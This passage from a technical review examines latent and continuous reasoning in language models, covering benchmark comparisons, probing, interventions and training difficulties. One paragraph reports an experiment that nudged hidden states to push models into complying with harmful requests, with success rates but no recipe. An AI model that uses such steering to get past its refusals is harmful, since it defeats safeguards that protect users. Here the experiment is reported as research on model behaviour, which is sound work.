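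The written baseline's accuracy also depends on how the training solutions are written. The 44.1% comes from a model trained on bare equations. When Shen and colleagues trained it on solutions in full sentences, its accuracy dropped to 34.8%, and CODI's dropped to 35.3%. The baseline's drop of about nine points is about as large as Coconut's gain over pause tokens.

One of their tests bears on the flexibility conjecture. They converted CODI's thoughts into the closest words, typically the intermediate results, and trained a fresh GPT-2 to write those words as its reasoning. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when the operators were included, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns more than its decoded words contain. That seems right, but ordinary symbols might still be able to express the missing part, because a model that writes complete equations also gets 44%.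 Equations show which numbers went into each result, which a list like "20, 7, 27" leaves out.

### Invented symbols

Removing the words but keeping the tokens is a cleaner test of whether words are the problem. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) gave language models 64 new symbols with no meaning in any language. Before it answers, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 tokens, using only these symbols.

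The symbols start with random embeddings, so the model must first learn to use them. Ramji and colleagues train it to do this in three rounds, each with two phases. In the first phase, the model receives a question, a full written solution, a row of symbols and the answer. The symbols are random in the first round and chosen by the model in later rounds. The symbol positions can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the symbols. In the second phase, the written solution is removed, and the model trains on symbols it has produced from the question alone, followed by the correct answer. After the three rounds, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, with another language model grading its responses.

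They tested on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AlpacaEval (general instructions, scored by how often a judge prefers the response) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA | Tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 142 |
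| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 169 |
| Written reasoning | 89.8 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 1,522 |
| Abstract symbols | 88.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 173 |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 1,671 |
| Abstract symbols, with reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 144 |

After reinforcement learning, the symbols roughly matched the accuracy of written reasoning on MATH-500 with less than a tenth of the tokens. They scored 1.8 points lower, a difference of nine problems out of 500, which is about what chance alone could produce. The pattern held for Qwen3-32B, where the symbols scored 94.6% against 95.0% for written reasoning, and for the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 Micro, where they scored 74.4% against 73.8%.

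The symbols also seem to do more than act as padding. Ramji and colleagues varied the size of the list from one symbol to 512. A one-symbol list is equivalent to a pause token trained with the full recipe. Scores rose as the list grew to about 64 symbols, then levelled off or fell slightly. Shuffling the symbols before the model answered cut its MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, no better than the original model. Some of that drop may come from showing the model sequences unlike any it trained on, but if the symbols were only padding, their order shouldn't matter.

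This result supports one part of the flexibility conjecture, that useful intermediate steps need not be words, but weakens another, that choosing from a finite list holds written reasoning back. One of 64 symbols gives the first layer at most 6 bits, about a third of what an ordinary token can, yet the model loses almost no accuracy while using far fewer steps. As with any token, the cache holds much more information than the symbol itself, and the training recipe depends on this.

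However, the results include no continuous method, so they can't show whether vectors would have done better or worse. They also don't include a model that went through reinforcement learning without intermediate steps. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on MATH-500 when trained to answer without written steps (88.6%) than when trained to use symbols (88.0%). The order was the same for the 32B model but reversed for the two smaller models. Much of the symbols' final lead could therefore come from reinforcement learning.

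The harder tests are even less convincing. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the version with symbols used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those can be abstract, so the model wrote over 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after its wordless reasoning ended, and it may well have solved the problems in that text. Its score of 24.4% was also within one problem of the original model's 23.3%.

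### Codes made from pictures of text

The codebook method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, called Discrete Latent Reasoning, adds a little noise $\epsilon_i$ to each vector $h_i$ from an image of written reasoning and then picks the nearest of 10,000 learned code vectors $c_k$:

$$a_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i + \epsilon_i - c_k\|$$

The number $a_i$ becomes a new item in the language model's vocabulary. A separate decoder learns to recover the written solution from the codes. The language model then trains in three stages. First, it learns to continue from codes to the matching text, and training changes only the layers that connect the codes to the model. Next, it learns to produce codes and an answer from a question. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and codes that the decoder can translate into text from which another model can reach the answer.

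The codes are thus wordless only in form. Training pushes them to be translatable, so their success can't support the part of the conjecture about results that no word expresses. It bears on the other part, whether a model loses accuracy when it has to choose from a finite list. GSM8K scores in per cent were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 27.4 | 13.9 |
| Coconut | 16.9 | 20.5 |
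| CODI | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Best continuous method in the comparison | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Discrete codes, with reinforcement learning | 62.2 | 43.4 |
| Written reasoning | 83.1 | 54.1 |

The table understates CODI's accuracy, which makes discrete codes look far better than continuous thoughts, though still worse than words. Its scores for the rival methods come from other papers. Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI on the same Llama model, or 49.7% when they trained it on full sentences. Their written baseline for full sentences was 54.1%, the same as in this table. Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?*, retrained CODI on the same model and got 46.1%. The codes, at 43.4%, are a little behind a properly working CODI.

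Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison on Qwen3-4B as well. The codes scored 47.4% before it, so about two thirds of their 22-point lead over the best continuous method comes from training that the continuous methods didn't get. Discrete codes may suit reinforcement learning better because they are easy to sample, but that would be an advantage in training rather than in what a code can hold.

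The fairest comparison in the paper is with Render-of-Thought, the continuous system that also learns from images of solutions. When the discrete system used the image encoder built into Qwen3-VL-4B, it needed about 31 codes per problem, close to Render-of-Thought's 32 vectors. Without reinforcement learning, the discrete system scored higher on GSM8K (44.2% to 37.8%) but lower on three other arithmetic tests, and its average was 1.2 points lower (54.2% to 55.4%). However, *CALR* found that Render-of-Thought's accuracy hardly depends on its vectors, so rounding them to codes should have little effect on accuracy.

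Codebook size is more informative. Accuracy improved as the codebook grew from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, but did not improve further at sizes up to 40,000. Ramji and colleagues found the same pattern at a much smaller scale. If too few bits per step were limiting these models, larger codebooks should have kept improving accuracy. However, large codebooks are hard to train, and many codes in the larger ones probably went unused.

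On harder problems, models are much less accurate with codes than with words. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.0% on MATH-500 with about 30 codes and 69.4% with about 310 written tokens, even though the written version had no reinforcement learning. Only the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did better with codes.

### Reasoning in a language the model has not practised

If continuous thoughts don't depend on words, they should depend less on which language the words would have been in. Bashir and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K in several languages, once with CODI and once with written reasoning. No problem appeared in more than one language. They left Urdu out of one round of training and included it in the other. Accuracy in per cent was:

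| Test language | CODI, no Urdu in training | Written, no Urdu | CODI, with Urdu | Written, with Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.5 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| French | 45.2 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 49.0 |
| German | 44.8 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| Chinese | 43.8 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 39.3 |
| Urdu | 12.3 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 30.9 |

CODI's scores varied less across languages than those of written reasoning, and they were almost twice as high on unseen Urdu. Bashir and colleagues take this as evidence that continuous thoughts are less tied to any one language.

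Output length explains at least part of the Urdu result. When the training data included no Urdu, written solutions in Urdu averaged 503 tokens, compared with 156 in English, and the experiment's maximum was 512. The model mostly kept generating until it hit the limit, and its accuracy fell below the 7.7% it scored before this training. CODI can't do this because it always stops after six thoughts. When the training data included Urdu, written solutions shrank to 199 tokens and the accuracy gap between the two methods narrowed to four points. CODI's accuracy also fell, from 46.5% in English to 12.3% in unseen Urdu, so its reasoning was hardly independent of language, although some of that fall must come from misreading the question.

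On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, CODI scored higher in every language. Its lead was 9 points in English and 13 in unseen Urdu, so most of the advantage does not come from transfer between languages. Bashir and colleagues used one random seed and did not examine the thoughts themselves. They also did not test a discrete wordless alternative, such as invented symbols. Those symbols belong to no language either, and if they carried over to Urdu just as well, the advantage would come from being wordless rather than continuous.

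### What a decisive test would hold equal

A decisive test would train one model in four versions, which reason in written tokens, invented symbols, continuous thoughts and pause tokens. The first three would take the same number of dependent steps. The accuracy gap between continuous thoughts and invented symbols would then show how much accuracy is lost by choosing from a finite list, and the gap between invented symbols and written tokens would show how much is lost by using words. Comparing them only at six steps would be unfair to the written version, because six tokens can barely hold one equation. The experimenters would have to run every version at the length that words need, about 25 tokens for GSM8K, as well as at the short lengths where continuous thoughts are supposed to do best.

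Any control with serial steps must pass some content from one step to the next, but the amount can vary. Choosing each step's output from a list of 2 symbols passes on 1 bit per step, a list of 64 passes on 6, and a list of 10,000 about 13. If the discretisation bottleneck matters, accuracy should rise with the length of the list, and continuous thoughts should be more accurate than the longest list. Both discrete systems have been tested with lists of different lengths, but neither has a continuous version with the same training.

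For the training data to be equal, each version should see the same written solutions as well as the same questions, and learn from them in the same way. Either all versions or none should get reinforcement learning. CODI's alignment loss would suit this well because it acts only on the colon before the answer, so it works whatever fills the earlier steps. The versions would still differ in that gradients flow through a continuous thought but not through a discrete choice. To remove that difference, the experimenters could add a version that rounds each thought to the nearest code on the forward pass, which discards information, but lets gradients pass as if it hadn't rounded. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* already uses this trick to train its codebook.

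Equal computation requires counting everything the model does. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) points out that studies of latent reasoning usually count only the latent steps, and gives the full cost of answering a question $q$ with $K$ latent steps as

$$C(q, K) = K + T_{\text{special}} + T_{\text{text}}(q, K)$$

where $T_{\text{special}}$ counts the markers around the latent steps and $T_{\text{text}}$ every token written afterwards. In its example from GSM8K, a model takes a single latent step and then writes 28 tokens, including three worked calculations, for a total cost of 31. A score from such a run says little about latent reasoning. The simplest remedy is to allow only the answer itself after the latent steps. The count should also include training, which is slower with continuous thoughts.

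ProsQA is unsuitable because a model can solve it without any reasoning steps. The test also needs to be large. At around 90% accuracy, a one-point difference between two versions equals two standard errors only with about 7,200 problems, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the two versions problem by problem. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

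## What probing and interventions find inside continuous thoughts

Accuracy scores cannot show what a continuous thought contains, so researchers either translate thoughts into something readable (probing) or change them and see whether the answer changes (intervention). Hao and colleagues started with a simple form of probing, in which they cut Coconut's reasoning short after one or two thoughts and made the model continue in words.

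In one ProsQA puzzle, the subject, Alex, belongs to four made-up categories, lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus, which lead to others. After one thought, the model's most probable next step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from grimpus. A model that always took the most probable step would have continued from lempus, so Hao and colleagues concluded that the first thought had kept several branches open. They compared this to breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away before going further. On arithmetic problems, the first thought often decoded to an intermediate value of the calculation.

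Spread-out probabilities are weak evidence of a search, though, because a language model that is merely unsure also divides its probability among several words. A parallel search would work out where each branch leads, and we can't tell from a figure of 0.33 whether the model did that. A more direct test would be to delete grimpus from the first thought and check whether rorpus disappears from the second.

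Hao and colleagues also found that the model solved more puzzles as they raised the number of thoughts from zero to six. But the model still wrote out any steps that the thoughts did not replace. With zero thoughts it had to write the whole path, and written paths often included links that weren't in the puzzle. Accuracy could have risen simply because the model had less to write.

### The same pattern without feedback

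Aswal and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on GPT-2 models that lacked parts of Coconut's design. As expected, Coconut showed more probability on the right categories and less uncertainty after the second thought than after the first. The version with pause tokens showed the same pattern, although it feeds nothing back to the first layer. A third model kept Coconut's feedback, but its curriculum mixed in examples from other stages 30% of the time. Its probabilities showed the opposite trend, starting high near Alex and falling with distance.

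The pattern therefore depends more on the curriculum than on the feedback. This makes sense because a model trained to write the third step right after two thoughts will learn to favour categories at the right distance, whatever the thoughts contain.

The arithmetic result also has a problem, because a model evidently doesn't need continuous thoughts to have readable intermediate values. When Aswal and colleagues decoded the hidden states at the thought positions, the pause-token model matched correct intermediate values more often than CODI did. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely after the first few.

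### Soft tokens under the logit lens

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition with the logit lens, a tool that applies the model's final scoring table to hidden states from earlier layers:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If this gives "north" a probability of 60% at layer 32 of 64, the usual interpretation is that the model favors "north" halfway through its computation. High entropy means that the probability is spread across many words. A model that really carried several candidates forward should show higher entropy with soft tokens than with ordinary ones.

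They ran QwQ-32B on MATH-500 both ways and applied the lens at five layers, once every 50 steps. The entropy curves were almost identical, and both fell to near zero at the last layer. Because the two chains could differ in content, they also stopped at every 50th step of a soft chain, kept everything before it the same, and compared the hidden states produced by the soft token with those produced by the embedding of its most likely word. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, or 0.998 in the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Where the soft token did make a difference, the likely candidates were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", so blending them added little exploration.

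But these soft tokens contained little superposition. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, the same as a choice between two words with probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%. Replacing such a blend with its top word barely changes the input, so we shouldn't expect it to change the hidden states.

Wu and colleagues got around this problem by making more balanced mixtures. They collected nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B on competition problems and ran each step with the soft token, with its top word alone and with its second word alone. The soft token and the top word led to nearly the same predictions, while the second word often led to completely different ones. They then picked steps where the two words led to different predictions and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed words associated with both. After that, the overlap with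 the top word's continuation rose to 100% and the overlap with the second word's continuation shrank.

Wu and colleagues call language models "single-threaded" for this reason. If each step mostly follows the top word, the next probabilities will favour that word's continuation, and the soft chain ends up close to greedy decoding. Consistent with this, the top words of a soft chain resembled the greedy chain much more closely than sampled chains did.

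In one benchmark run, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the three most likely tokens equal weight. QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of MATH-500, compared with 97.1% for ordinary reasoning, though its chains were about a quarter longer. This result is harder to explain because equal weights leave no top token to follow. Perhaps the model used the context to select the token that fit. The run also had a rule that ends soft reasoning when the model is confident, so we don't know how many steps used these mixtures.

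Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pretraining causes the collapse, because a model trained to predict single tokens learns to commit to one in its last layers. To test this, they mixed random tokens in equal parts and fed the mixture to Qwen2-1.5B. Entropy collapsed in the last layers however many tokens they mixed, but it stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. This control is weak because a network with random weights gives nearly even probabilities to the whole vocabulary even when its input is a single word. Its high entropy therefore doesn't show that it preserved the mixture.

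### Coconut without its thoughts

Soft tokens come from models that were never trained on them, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues next tested Coconut. Their fine-tuned GPT-2 solved 99.0% of ProsQA puzzles with six thoughts, and 96.6% when they removed the thoughts and asked for the answer immediately. A model that wrote out its reasoning solved 85.3%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also used the output table to track the probability each thought gave to the correct next category, to wrong neighbours and to the final answer. In the written chains, the next category dominated until the last step, as expected if the model is working through the path, whereas in Coconut the final answer dominated from the start. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

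The thoughts may still matter for a few puzzles. Of the 500 test puzzles, the model got 17 wrong without thoughts and all 17 right with them. For these 17, the answer received only 25% to 35% of the probability during the thoughts, so the model had apparently not determined it in advance. The overall scores imply that the model also got five puzzles wrong with thoughts that it got right without them.

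Models trained from scratch gave a different result. These used a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Accuracy in per cent was:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Without thoughts | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

In the two-layer model, probability was split in the thoughts between the correct next node and its competitors, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take as a sign of superposition. Zhu and colleagues proved their search theorem for a two-layer construction. The pattern remained when the model first learned to write out its reasoning, so next-token training cannot fully explain why the pattern is absent elsewhere. The second explanation from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues is that larger models have enough spare capacity to find shortcuts.

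The table supports this less than it seems to. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score of 13.8% means the model usually named neither of them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had trained these models to name the first node of the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without thoughts, a model may well be answering a different question, in which case its low score is weak evidence of how much the thoughts contributed.

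The 12-layer model, by contrast, mostly failed to learn the task. It scores 62% with or without thoughts, which is not much better than guessing, so it can hardly have found a shortcut to the right answer. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because the fine-tuned GPT-2 also has 12 layers and clearly did find a shortcut, but it had been pretrained and then trained on full written solutions.

### Swaps, noise and zeros

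Removing a thought removes a pass through the network along with the thought's content. Replacing it with something else keeps the number of passes the same. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving each question the thoughts or the written chain that belonged to another. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was:

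| Model | Written, own chain | Written, swapped | Coconut, own thoughts | Coconut, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written chains changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping thoughts changed 8% to 23%. In a second test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues nudged hidden states to try to make the model comply with a harmful request. With Llama 3 8B, this worked half the time for written reasoning and 5% of the time for thoughts. With Qwen 2.5, the rates were 12% and 10%, respectively. They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders.

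The models had learned to use thoughts only on ProntoQA, a set of simple logic problems, and not on MMLU or harmful requests. ProntoQA was poorly suited to teaching this, because Coconut's curriculum gives near-perfect scores there even without thoughts. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that thoughts learned on an easy task do nothing on an unrelated one.

In the same paper, Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions preceded by a passage that hinted at the answer. The model scored almost 100% when the hint was right, 13% when there was no hint and almost zero when the hint was wrong. Errors caused by wrong hints rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But the second round also gave the model more practice with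 the hints, and the researchers had no comparison model that kept reasoning in words.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach the opposite conclusion, that thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They trained a linear map from thoughts to the hidden states of a model writing out the same solution, and the mapped thoughts came much closer to those states than the raw ones did. However, both sets of vectors depend on the same question, so some resemblance is likely even if the thoughts contain no reasoning. Their interventions also provide little support for the conclusion. Deleting every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Swapping in another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, whereas swapping in another problem's written chain changed 95%.

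Editing an early thought in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer was more successful, changing up to 24.1% of answers. This shows that a thought can influence the model's answer, but not that the thoughts were doing so before the edit, since pushing almost any part of the input in the most helpful direction should have some effect.

The effect of removing a hidden state depends heavily on what replaces it. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tested a model that switches between writing and hidden-state feedback, on problems where it had used the feedback and answered correctly. Replacing the state with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and replacing the state with a random vector of the same length lowered it by 9.5. The paper takes this as evidence that the latent step contributes to the answer. But skipping the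 step also removes all of its content, so most of the drop from zeros must come from the zeros themselves, an input the model never normally receives. The three figures also fit a sample of only 21 problems, in which case the random vector made two answers wrong and skipping made four wrong.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found the same order of severity in a chess model and drew the opposite conclusion. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, learned to explain a position in five sections and then name a move. Training replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts, after which reinforcement learning rewarded legal, good moves. Kshirsagar then put other things in the thought positions. The percentage of legal moves was:

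| In the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

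An average thought worked as well as the real ones, so the model didn't depend on board-specific information in its thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered performance by two points, a drop just distinguishable from chance in the larger sample. Reinforcement learning made the model more resistant to having its thoughts replaced with zeros but no more dependent on them. Kshirsagar argues that latent reasoning improved the model's weights during training and that the model hardly uses the thoughts afterwards.

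The chess setup made this conclusion easy to reach. The model still wrote three of the five sections after its thoughts, and could still do any reasoning that mattered there. It was also bad at chess, finding the engine's preferred move only 9% or 10% of the time at every stage of training, about what Kshirsagar expects from random legal moves. The results also come from a single training run.

### What a lens made of words can miss

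The logit lens converts each hidden state into probabilities over words. The full set of probabilities would lose little information, but in practice researchers look at the top few words or a single entropy figure. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' charts of the ProsQA thoughts include only the names in the puzzle, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, so a thought that gave those names 1% of its probability could look the same as one that gave them 99%. If thoughts hold results that no word expresses, these summaries could miss them.

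The logit lens can miss a lot even when the content is ordinary language. Kshirsagar compares it with the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a state in a middle layer will affect the last layer and only then applies the scoring table. On written chess commentary, at layer 28 of 40, the Jacobian lens identified the piece the model was about to name 94% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for the logit lens. By about layer 34, both were close to perfect. When the logit lens finds nothing in a middle layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is there.

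Kshirsagar found nothing coherent in the chess thoughts with the better lens, the Jacobian lens, and argues that its success on commentary makes this result trustworthy. That is fair for verbal content, but this lens also outputs a list of words, so correctly predicting "knight" doesn't show that it could detect a wordless summary of a position. The thoughts for different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, but two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by 13% of their length. In a vector of 5,120 numbers, a difference that size could encode far more information than a description of a chessboard needs. The replacement test is better evidence because an average thought loses any wordless description of the board along with everything else, and the model still played just as many legal moves.

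The main advantage of interventions over probing is that they work whatever form the content takes, so the negative results on ProsQA and chess also apply to content that isn't in words.

### Where the thoughts do matter

Arithmetic is different. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts on GSM8K, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Some of Coconut's drop is probably because thoughts were always present by the end of its training. A model that Hao and colleagues trained on the same curriculum without any thoughts scored 21.6%. The variant with the disturbed curriculum improved without thoughts, from 30.8% to 39.1%, perhaps because its training had kept including written-out steps.

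Aswal and colleagues also saved a model's hidden states from one problem and inserted some of them while it worked on another problem with a different answer. In Coconut and CODI, inserting the states from all the thought positions moved the output towards the first problem's answer more effectively than inserting those from the question. The number of passes is the same in every run, so the effect must come from what the states contain. The same transfer had no effect on ProsQA.

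Much of this content seems to be verbal. On tasks where the thoughts are necessary, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that the correct written steps can be decoded from the thoughts for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. The other 7% to 35% could reflect wordless reasoning, an unusual route to the answer or an inadequate decoder. Without access to the reference solution, the paper's method found a valid chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Decoding the right numbers also doesn't prove that a thought holds nothing else, and a model that Shen and colleagues trained on the words decoded from CODI's thoughts did worse than CODI.

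A more powerful decoder might settle this, but the available ones often shape the thoughts they are supposed to read. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zheng and Lee (2026) train a second language model to turn thoughts back into the written steps they replaced. This decoder isn't tied to the scoring table, so it can read codes that the logit lens can't. But the reasoning model is trained alongside the decoder and learns to produce thoughts the decoder can translate. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a related trade-off. Closer supervision makes models less likely to ignore their thoughts, but it also makes the thoughts less able to represent several possibilities at once.

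### From superposition to flexibility

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest flexibility as a reason to keep pursuing continuous thoughts even though superposition seems to fail. This argument by elimination only works if continuous thoughts have an advantage left to explain. On ProsQA they have hardly any, because the model does almost as well without them. If anything, the result counts against both ideas. If removing a thought has no effect, the model doesn't need what the thought holds, whether that is a set of candidates or a result that has no name.

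The soft-token experiments provide even less evidence about flexibility, since a blend of "north" and "east" is already made of words. However, their explanation for the collapse counts against flexibility. If pretraining teaches the last layers to settle on one word, then the last hidden state, which Coconut feeds back, is a poor place to keep a wordless result. The signs of superposition in models trained from scratch aren't evidence for flexibility either, because every node in those puzzles has its own token.

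Arithmetic is the more promising place to look. Aswal and colleagues measured which directions in a thought most influenced the training loss and kept the smallest set that accounted for 95% of the total influence. Erasing these directions lowered accuracy on GSM8K in every model they tested, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. They have not yet established whether the important directions correspond to words.

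GPT-2's scoring table has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers each, so any direction can be written as a combination of words. Calling a direction wordless is therefore useful only if no short combination comes close to it. Aswal and colleagues propose searching for short combinations with the Jacobian lens. It would be direct evidence for the flexibility conjecture if the search failed for some of the important directions and erasing just those directions made the model worse at arithmetic.

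## How continuous steps change training

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that continuous thoughts might also help because a model learns more easily with them, regardless of what the thoughts hold. A single choice of token has no useful gradient, while gradients pass directly through a vector, and this is the usual argument for why continuous thoughts are easier to train. But training works with averages over many choices, and those averages change smoothly with the model's parameters.

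Models often learn from written solutions, where every token is given in advance and the loss on each one is already a smooth function of the model's parameters. Choosing tokens makes training harder only when the model has to learn from the results of its own reasoning.

### Smoothness and noise

Suppose a model chooses between "north" and "east" and earns a reward of 1 for north and 0 for east. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of north, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward for one choice jumps between 0 and 1, but the expected reward is $p$, which has a slope everywhere:

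$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p) = 0.25 \quad \text{at } p = 0.5$$

This slope is hard to estimate from samples. Policy-gradient methods, the standard approach in reinforcement learning, multiply the reward by the slope of the log-probability of whatever the model chose. For north, this gives $1 \times (1-p) = 0.5$. For east it gives zero, because the reward is zero. The average is 0.25, which is the true slope, but the standard deviation is also 0.25, so a single sample gives a poor estimate. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.025.

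Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward takes less computation than averaging and removes the noise, because north and east then both give exactly 0.25. This works so well only because the example is tiny. If the same parameter controlled 50 choices in a row and only the first affected the reward, the true slope would still be 0.25, but a one-sample estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2.5, or 1.75 with the baseline, because the other 49 choices would get credit or blame for a reward they didn't affect.

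A continuous mixture avoids sampling altogether. The model feeds forward $p\,e_{\text{north}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{east}}$, and if the reward $f$ is a smooth function of that input, a single run gives an exact gradient. But it is the gradient of a different objective:

$$f\big(p\,e_{\text{north}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{east}}\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad p\,f(e_{\text{north}}) + (1-p)\,f(e_{\text{east}})$$

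The two are equal for every $p$ only if $f$ is linear between the two embeddings, but Wu and colleagues found that language models mostly follow the top word in a mixture. In an extreme case, the reward would climb from 0 to 1 near $p = 0.5$, for example as $1/(1+e^{-40(p-0.5)})$. The slope with respect to $\theta$ is then 2.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.003 at $p = 0.7$, where sampling would have an expected slope of 0.21. So the mixture can bring back the flat stretches and sudden jumps that it was supposed to remove. Researchers have to measure how sharply a real model's loss curves.

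### Backpropagation through a chain of thoughts

Backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the loss and working backwards through every operation that led to it. In Coconut, the answer depends on the last thought $h_n$, which depends on the one before, and so on back to the first. Leaving out the cache, the gradient at the first thought is a product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_n}\, J_n\, J_{n-1} \cdots J_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

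If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.8, about a quarter of it is left after six steps and less than a billionth after 100. If each step multiplies it by 1.2, it has tripled after six steps and grown 83-million-fold after 100. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients familiar from older recurrent networks.

The same matrices determine how an error in one thought affects the next. A chain that shrinks errors in every direction therefore also shrinks the gradient used to train it. Rounding removes small errors completely, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it passes no gradient back. The cache reduces the problem by letting the answer attend directly to the first thought, which gives some of the gradient a shorter path back.

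Backpropagation also takes a lot of time and memory here. The forward passes have to run one after another, and backpropagation then works through them in reverse, so the intermediate results of every pass must stay in memory until it reaches them. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, say these demands limited Coconut to six thoughts. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* tested Coconut with up to 21, but both numbers are far below the hundreds of tokens in an ordinary written solution.

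Shortening the backward pass saves memory and computation. The recipe in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) runs a looped model's full recurrence but sends gradients only through the last two high-level and two low-level cycles. The cycles share weights, so training changes the early cycles too, but no gradient directly trains them to prepare for later ones. The recipe also adds a little noise to the recurrent states to discourage brittle solutions, and clips large gradients.

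### Training without a curriculum

Hao and colleagues reported the following accuracies, in per cent, for Coconut with its curriculum and for a version trained only on questions and answers:

| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut without its curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Coconut with its curriculum | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

The most striking result is on ProntoQA, where 52.4% is barely better than guessing because the questions are true or false. A model with no thoughts gets 93.8%, so adding the thoughts kept the model from learning something it could otherwise learn.

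Zou and colleagues offer a proof that training without a curriculum must fail. They assume that the model learns its thoughts by imitation, and that an unobserved ideal policy produces thoughts that lead to correct answers. Without a curriculum, they argue, the model learns from its own thoughts, which are mostly shortcuts that map surface patterns to answers. If these shortcuts succeed less often than the ideal thoughts, a model fitted to them stays worse than the ideal policy however much data it gets.

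The proof is a single constructed example with three possible thoughts: an expert one, a shortcut and an irrelevant one. Only the expert thought leads to the right answer, but the training data contain only the shortcut. A model fitted to these data puts nearly all its probability on the shortcut and almost never answers correctly.

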